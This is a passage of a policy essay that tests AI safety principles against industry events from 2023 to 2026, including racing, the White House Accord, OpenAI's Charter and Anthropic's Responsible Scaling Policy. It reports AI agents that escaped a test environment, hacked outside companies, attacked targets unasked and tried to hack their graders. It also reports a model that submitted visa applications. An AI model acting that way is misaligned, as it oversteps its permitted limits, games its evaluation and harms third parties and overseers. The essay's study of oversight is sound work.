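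| Low exposure | A loses little by being the only careful one (here it loses 26, which is a lot). |
| Low advantage | A gains little by being the only careless one (36). |
| Shared downside | A does badly when both are careless (0). |

Developers can build trust by letting outsiders check their work. Principle 5 addresses only the teams, although they have much less control over the other four factors, which depend partly on liability law, regulation and customers. Askell and colleagues saw cooperation as a supplement where these ordinary pressures on companies are too weak.

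### Reports of corner-cutting

The race became public soon after ChatGPT came out. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. These launch dates show that the companies were competing, but they don't prove that either was careless, since a company can finish its tests and still time a release to upstage a rival.

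The evidence on testing is mostly about OpenAI, which spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. According to one employee, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers were getting only days with new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

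That same month OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement. Even so, the policy follows the same reasoning as the trailing developer in *Racing to the Precipice*, who accepts less safety to keep up with a rival.

In September 2026, a more serious report by *The New York Times* found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

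Much of this reporting relies on unnamed employees, and OpenAI gets more press coverage than most of its rivals. Shorter tests may also be better if software now does the slow parts. Still, the prediction in principle 5 comfortably passes the foresight test, and developers now say much the same thing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. The reports count against OpenAI on compliance, but there is too little evidence about testing times at other companies to judge them.

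### What cooperation there has been

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This comes close to satisfying principle 5, although outsiders see little of what the companies share and can't tell whether any company changed a release because of it.

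The best example is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests, while o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, matched or beat Anthropic's own models in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, refusing up to 70% of the time in some tests, and that its own models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Each company therefore published unflattering results about its own models as well as its competitor's. But the models were already on sale, so no result could have delayed a launch. That summer Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but kept access open for safety testing.

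Companies have also begun to disclose accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all reported in 2026 that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Other developers can learn from such a report, and publishing one does some harm to the company's reputation, so this counts for more than membership of a forum. By October, a new US federal task force had told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force took this first action because an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

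The hope in principle 5 has therefore come partly true. Developers have cooperated on research, test methods and, lately, incidents. Until the summer of 2026, however, they had not jointly agreed to hold back a launch until everyone has finished testing, the step that would matter most in the payoff tables.

### The July letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that AI development might have to be paced so that society could adapt.

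A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to the work (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A company could support all this without delaying its own work. The request was still a change from principle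 5, because employees of rival companies were saying in public that the companies needed a government to make cooperation work.

### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents in the July breach had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets without being asked to and trying to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

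The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
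3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Pacing in this plan does not mean halting training. Amodei said that calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He thought extra time studying current models would be worthwhile.

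The second step includes a legal problem that principle 5 leaves out, since the Asilomar participants told teams to cooperate actively but did not say how to do so lawfully. Some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", as Amodei put it, and need government support. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making deals about what they sell and when, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one of those deals. Askell and colleagues had discussed this difficulty in 2019.

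Elon Musk agreed with the essay within an hour, Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). All four men had been at Asilomar in 2017. Nearly ten years later, after years of competing hard with one another, they publicly endorsed a stronger version of principle 5.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet. His suspicion has some basis, since large companies could bear the cost of embedded evaluators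 more easily than start-ups. But Sacks overlooks the incentives shown in the payoff tables. A developer that slows down alone may lose the race and reduce nobody's risk, which is why it would want a rule that also covers its rivals. A better test of sincerity is whether a company takes the steps that work even when it takes them alone, and Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is one of those steps. By November it had begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

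Competition with China limits the whole plan. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead is the Δ of the race model, in which a leader can take more care over safety only to the extent that it is ahead. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

### The White House Accord

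On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" describes four layers of controls and audits. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) goes through each one. The commitment had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

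| Layer | What each company agreed to do | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
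| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, which is probably the closest any of them has come to signing principle 5. The Accord creates no legal duties for now, but the companies accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

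The Accord is better drafted than principle 5, because two raters could easily agree on whether a company had hired an auditor by December 31. They would find it harder to agree on whether the auditor was any good, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The four-layer framework does less for cooperation than the title suggests. Each company promises to manage its own safety practices, and the auditors report to a committee of that company's own board. Rivals would need to learn what the auditors found to become more confident that everyone is testing properly, but the published accounts of the four layers mention no duty to tell them. No layer limits how fast a company may go either, so an auditor could confirm that every control works as intended at a company that is racing.

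### The race to the top

Anthropic has long had a different answer to racing, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". In the November essay, he describes it as a way to change the whole industry from inside. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented people and so put pressure on competitors, and public analysis of the risks helps society oversee the companies. Amodei insists that it does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

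Hiring is the most concrete part of the argument. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and expensive, but it is a company head's account of his own strategy, and he gives no names or numbers. The mechanism should work best for practices that job candidates can see from outside the company.

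The main objection is that even a safety-minded entrant adds a competitor to the race. In the version of the race model where nobody knows anyone's capability, going from four teams to five reduces safety by a fifth, unless the newcomer also lowers enmity by a fifth. That could happen if the other teams trusted the newcomer enough to mind less if it won. Years of feuding between the big AI companies suggest that this didn't happen.

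Saunders sharpens the objection by defining racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because you think it better that you win than that somebody else does. By this definition, a company can be racing even if its speed has no effect on the others. Amodei would presumably say that the race to the top is about setting an example, not winning. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and a company that uses this as a reason to go faster than would otherwise be safe is racing by Saunders's definition.

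There is some evidence for both sides. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to required safeguards, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind with another in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. This fast uptake fits the idea of a race to the top. But companies also copy each other in loosening their commitments. All the leading ones later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and OpenAI's 2025 revision made some of its precautions depend on those of its rivals.

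The early history of acceleration favours Anthropic. It had a version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI started the public race with ChatGPT a few months later, which also shows how little one company's restraint could do. By April 2023 Anthropic was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to fundraising documents that *TechCrunch* obtained. Amodei now concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Nobody can say how fast other developers would have moved without Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI and might have made that company faster, or more careful, if they had stayed.

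Embedded evaluators are a more recent test of whether other developers will adopt a demanding practice. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and 17 days later five other companies agreed to external auditors under the Accord. Amodei counts the Accord as encouraging similar steps across the industry. However, the July breach had given the White House its own reasons to act, and the other companies accepted a weaker commitment. An embedded evaluator works inside the company all year and can examine how the company trains its models, whereas the Accord asks an auditor only to assess whether the company's controls are working.

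## Promises to stop or pause when a condition is met

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to check their own work, but none of them promised in it to stop competing with a rival. OpenAI had made that promise in the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that a late race to build AGI would leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

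Such a promise takes effect when a stated condition, its trigger, is met. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Few clauses in the early statements include both a number and a time limit, so this one should be easy to test.

### The trigger, word by word

The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether the condition has been met. By default OpenAI's own managers and directors would decide, although other people are better placed to judge some parts of the question.

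| Words | Who could judge | On what evidence | What the Charter leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | OpenAI's directors | The project's mission, ownership and conduct | Whose values count, and whether the term describes the AI or the people building it |
| "safety-conscious" | Outside graders and auditors | Safety policies, test results, incidents | Whether being more careful than OpenAI is enough |
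| "comes close" | The rival itself | Unreleased models and research plans | How OpenAI would find out |
| AGI | Economists, or a panel of experts | Comparisons of AI and people at paid work | Whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages |
| "better-than-even chance" in two years | Forecasters | Probability estimates | Whose estimate counts when forecasters disagree |

It is hard to establish that a developer is "safety-conscious", even though outsiders now grade developers on safety. Anthropic comes first in the Future of Life Institute's index, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, as saying that neither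 Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. If people who have worked at Anthropic disagree about this, its main competitor is badly placed to judge.

The definition of AGI is also hard to apply. A language model that beats everyone at desk jobs can't do nursing or bricklaying, which are also economically valuable. Whether such a model "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" depends on how you measure the amount of each kind of work.

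It is also hard to check, even afterwards, whether a rival had a 50% chance of success within two years. If OpenAI put a rival's chances at 45% and the rival succeeded, the estimate could still have been reasonable. OpenAI wrote only that the trigger "might be" these odds, so a rival could reach them without OpenAI accepting that the clause applied.

What OpenAI would have to do next is no clearer. "Stop competing" could mean halting the training of new models or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale, and "assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over computer chips. The other project would have to agree to the help, and competition authorities would probably want to review the deal.

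### The March 2026 argument

daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises an essay from March 2026 that applied the clause to the facts of the day. Sam Altman's predictions for AGI had shortened to roughly two years, and public leaderboards ranked OpenAI's main models behind those of Anthropic and Google. On that basis, the essay argued, OpenAI technically met its own triggering condition and should stop competing. The essay used the case to show how far a company's founding ideals can drift from its economic incentives.

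The best reply is that a forecast of AGI is different from a forecast that one particular rival will build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of somebody building AGI within two years, and a 40% chance that Anthropic is first if somebody does. Anthropic's chance of building it first within two years is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, well below the trigger.

This reply depends on the meaning of "success". If success means building AGI, even after someone else has, Anthropic's chance could be much closer to 60%, because leading developers tend to catch up with each other within months. The same facts would then give the opposite answer about whether the condition is met.

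The leaderboards are weaker evidence than the forecasts because they rank only released models, and companies may have stronger ones. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than anything it was selling had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize math problems. And if both Anthropic and Google were ahead in March, the clause provides no way to choose which of them to assist.

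The essay therefore didn't establish that OpenAI had broken its promise, but it did show that the company had no procedure for keeping it. OpenAI could have committed to publishing a yearly assessment of how close each rival was to building AGI and how careful it was being. The Charter doesn't require such an assessment, so the condition could be met without anyone at the company having to notice.

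### Whether the clause still exists

A month later, many reports, including *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, said that OpenAI had deleted the clause. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called the change a 180-degree shift. The reports were reacting to *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five principles on 26 April: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them involves stopping for a rival.

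But Altman didn't withdraw the Charter or even mention it. On 24 June 2026 the Charter page still carried the clause in full, although OpenAI (2026) had written in its policy agenda of 3 June that the five new principles guide its work. OpenAI had left the promise out of its new statement but had not deleted it from the Charter, at least as of 24 June.

The clause also has some limited legal backing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticised the original plan, treats this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions". It also notes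 that the clause doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI abandoned the Charter altogether, but a court seems much less likely to order OpenAI to help Anthropic because Anthropic had "come close".

The restructuring didn't produce an independent judge either. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, found that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's controlling non-profit also sit on the company's board. Nearly everyone deciding whether to stop competing would therefore also have obligations to investors. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, but the committee isn't required to use this power, and using it doesn't involve helping anyone.

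In place of the clause, Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it must collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. This covers a case the Charter misses, in which OpenAI is ahead and should slow down. But it sets no condition for pausing, and because it is only an expectation, nobody could show that OpenAI had breached it.

The clause showed foresight, since developers did end up in the kind of race that worried OpenAI in 2018. Its fit is poor because too many of its words can be read in more than one way. Compliance is untested. OpenAI has retained the wording but seems to have stopped relying on it.

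### AGI in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI also used AGI as a trigger in a business contract, where vague wording can cost a lot of money. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI. Not For Private Gain noted that this left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that served humanity best.

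The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract with Microsoft. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to apply than the Charter's, but it measures how much money the systems can make rather than how well they work compared with people. A popular chatbot might pass without outperforming people at most work, and a system that did outperform them might fail if rivals with equally good systems kept prices low.

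In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. In February 2026 both companies said that the definition of AGI and the process remained the same.

The arrangement lasted two more months. On 27 April, the day after Altman published the new principles, the companies announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison and *The Verge* both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

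That September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as techtrenches.dev recounts. Before April, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, with Microsoft's payments at stake. By September the phrase had no contractual effect, but it could still affect the Charter. If OpenAI already has AGI, no rival can come close to building it "before we do", so the stop-and-assist clause can never apply. OpenAI could therefore in effect end its promise by announcing that it has AGI. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the launch materials didn't include its own test of such work.

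### If-then levels at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a later and much more careful attempt at the same form of promise. OpenAI's trigger concerned a rival, whose work it can't inspect. Anthropic wrote its triggers about its own models, which it can test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Anthropic fully tests a model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. This means four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements.
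2. Researchers compare the model with set capability thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
3. If Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below a threshold, it acts as though the model has passed it.
4. The model then needs stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).
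5. If those aren't ready, Anthropic uses interim measures that give the same assurance. If even those fail, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights. It also pauses the training of equally capable models until the ASL-3 security standard is in place.

The policy names two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, to decide whether a model is below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Both work for the company. They share the decision with the board before going ahead.

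The third step is the cleverest because it makes doubt a reason for caution. It seems to have worked. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the requirement pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The costs to the company were reasonable.

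However, Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop employees with sophisticated access. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. This may well be right, but Anthropic should expect questions about why it changed the standard just as it came into force.

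Precise rules also make small failures visible. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its page of policy updates that in 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. An outsider could object to the longer interval, but the original deadline made it possible to tell that the tests were late.

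*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in regulating frontier AI. The stop-and-assist clause has not been adopted nearly as widely.

### Where the thresholds gave way

Anthropic found it much harder than expected to judge whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

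Ambiguity matters more when the company that judges whether the trigger has been met also pays for the consequences. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a developer *C*, while keeping quiet would cost it *L* if outsiders found out, with probability *p*. Keeping quiet is cheaper on average whenever *pL* is less than *C*. If *C* is $1 billion and *L* is $3 billion, this is true when the chance of discovery is below one in three. Ambiguous tests lower *p*, because the company can always point to something the model couldn't do, and stricter safeguards raise *C*.

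Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason to change the policy. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 suggests that it resisted the incentive at least once, when the safeguards were feasible. The incentive would have been harder to resist at the next levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined, and the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

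A footnote in the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

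That turned an exception for disasters into one for ordinary competition. Most readers seem to have missed it and thought the promise to pause was firm. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for failing to correct them.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it can't keep risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

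Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and a single company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic could have kept the old form by making the higher levels easy to satisfy, but said this would have undermined their purpose. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause while others went ahead.

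Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny. They also thought a real pause would have been a convincing warning to governments, and they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could also have promised things within its own control, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

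On reflection they became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote had always made the promise conditional. They compared three courses open to the company:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, but fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk.
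- It could drop the promise and explain why.

They preferred the last. Anthropic also introduced a roadmap of public safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which assess overall risk and cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund valued both but noted that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

Their defence is convincing on honesty, because a promise that a company expects to break misleads anyone who relies on it. But the defence doesn't show that the old promise was useless. Staff could have cited it in an argument with management, and journalists could have asked about it before every launch.

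Version 3.0 still includes some promises to delay, all of which depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead has gone |
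| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

No row covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely case. The burden of proof has also shifted. In version 2.2, doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic must now conclude that a model is highly capable, and have clear or strong evidence about its competitors, before it is required to delay.

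Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 still has no separate threshold for hacking ability, which became the most visible danger of the summer. Earlier versions treated hacking ability only as something to keep assessing.

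The roadmap goals have done better than their "nonbinding" label suggests. Anthropic aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of attacking its own chemical and biological safeguards that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged this itself, but the goal's date and comparison gave outsiders something specific to ask about. Another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

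### When rivals lack safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 rule lets it relax its own requirements if a rival's release is poorly protected. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's rule about releases is better drafted than Anthropic's old footnote in one respect: everyone can see a release, whereas whether a rival is "on track" to pass a threshold has to be forecast. But the rule doesn't cover a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally, and it lets OpenAI decide whether its own conditions are met.

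Both provisions let the least careful company influence everyone else. Suppose two developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 3. If the two careful companies only had to stay ahead of the third, each could drop to 4 and still comply. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but its effect depends heavily on how strictly OpenAI interprets the word "meaningfully". In version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises to raise it if its competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This leaves Anthropic with less to abandon under pressure, but the public has less protection if no company raises its safeguards first.

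### Pauses without a trigger

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He wrote that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

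Anthropic did not attribute the delay to a threshold it had written down beforehand, and neither did OpenAI when it paused training after the July breach.

Anthropic's delay reflects well on its conduct and suggests that Williams and Freund were too pessimistic about its willingness to pause. Pausing may also cost companies less than they fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement, though the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and one morning's trading is thin evidence. But the delay does not prove that good judgement works better than triggers. Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, so a voluntary pause gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to next time.

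Amodei now proposes, among other measures, a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards required before each step up.

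Shared rules would answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone, and a public body would be a more independent judge than a chief executive. But the biology tests would still be ambiguous. A regulator with the same evidence would be just as unsure, and would need something like version 2.2's rule that doubt counts as crossing the threshold.

### A checklist for triggers

Anyone drafting a promise to stop or pause should be able to fill in all five rows.

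| Part | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Observable event | Something outsiders can see or check, and what happens if the evidence is unclear | "Comes close" let two readers reach opposite answers from the same facts. |
| Named judge | A person or body with access to the evidence and nothing to gain from the answer | OpenAI would judge its own competitor, and Anthropic judges its own models. |
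| Deadline | A date by which the judge must publish an answer, even if the answer is no | Nobody at OpenAI had to check whether the Charter's condition was true. |
| Affordable cost | An action the company could survive, with larger steps only for larger dangers | Anthropic met ASL-3 but withdrew the promise before the costlier levels. |
| Rule for rivals | What changes if competitors don't follow, in the main text | Readers missed Anthropic's footnote and felt misled. |

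A clause that follows the checklist might read: "If our model scores above 60% on the named hacking test, or if we have not published a score within 30 days of finishing training, we will not release it until our outside auditor confirms that the listed safeguards work. The auditor will publish its answer within 60 days. If a competitor releases a model that scores above 60% without these safeguards, we may ask the auditor to approve a shorter list of safeguards, and we will publish the request the same day."

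The clause's first sentence applies when the company reports no result as well as when the result is bad, so the company can't avoid the trigger by not running the test. A large developer could bear a sixty-day delay. The test is the weak point, because developers can train a model to do badly on it, and a score that signals danger one year may be ordinary the next. The auditor would therefore need the right to replace the test, and the clause should specify how often.

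## Pledges against AI weapons

Other pledges need no trigger because they rule out an act altogether, and the clearest of these concern weapons. Asilomar principle 18, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," resembles these pledges but doesn't specify who should avoid the race. An arms race takes at least two countries, so no company or single government can break the principle alone. A country that built thousands of these weapons would arguably still comply if no rival tried to match it.

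Principle 18 identified a real problem, but people could already see it in 2017, so the principle passes the foresight test more as a description than a prediction. Toby Walsh told the Future of Life Institute that militaries were already racing, and with "stupid AI" that couldn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. If Walsh was right, governments were already breaching the principle when the conference adopted it. Conn (2017) noted in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the Pentagon had requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget.

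### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

Many AI researchers had already signed a more specific open letter, released at a conference in July 2015, which asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. The signers compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and to the physicists who had supported a ban on blinding lasers. The laser ban is the most encouraging of these precedents because governments agreed to it in 1995, before armies had put such lasers into wide use, and under the UN convention that now deals with autonomous weapons.

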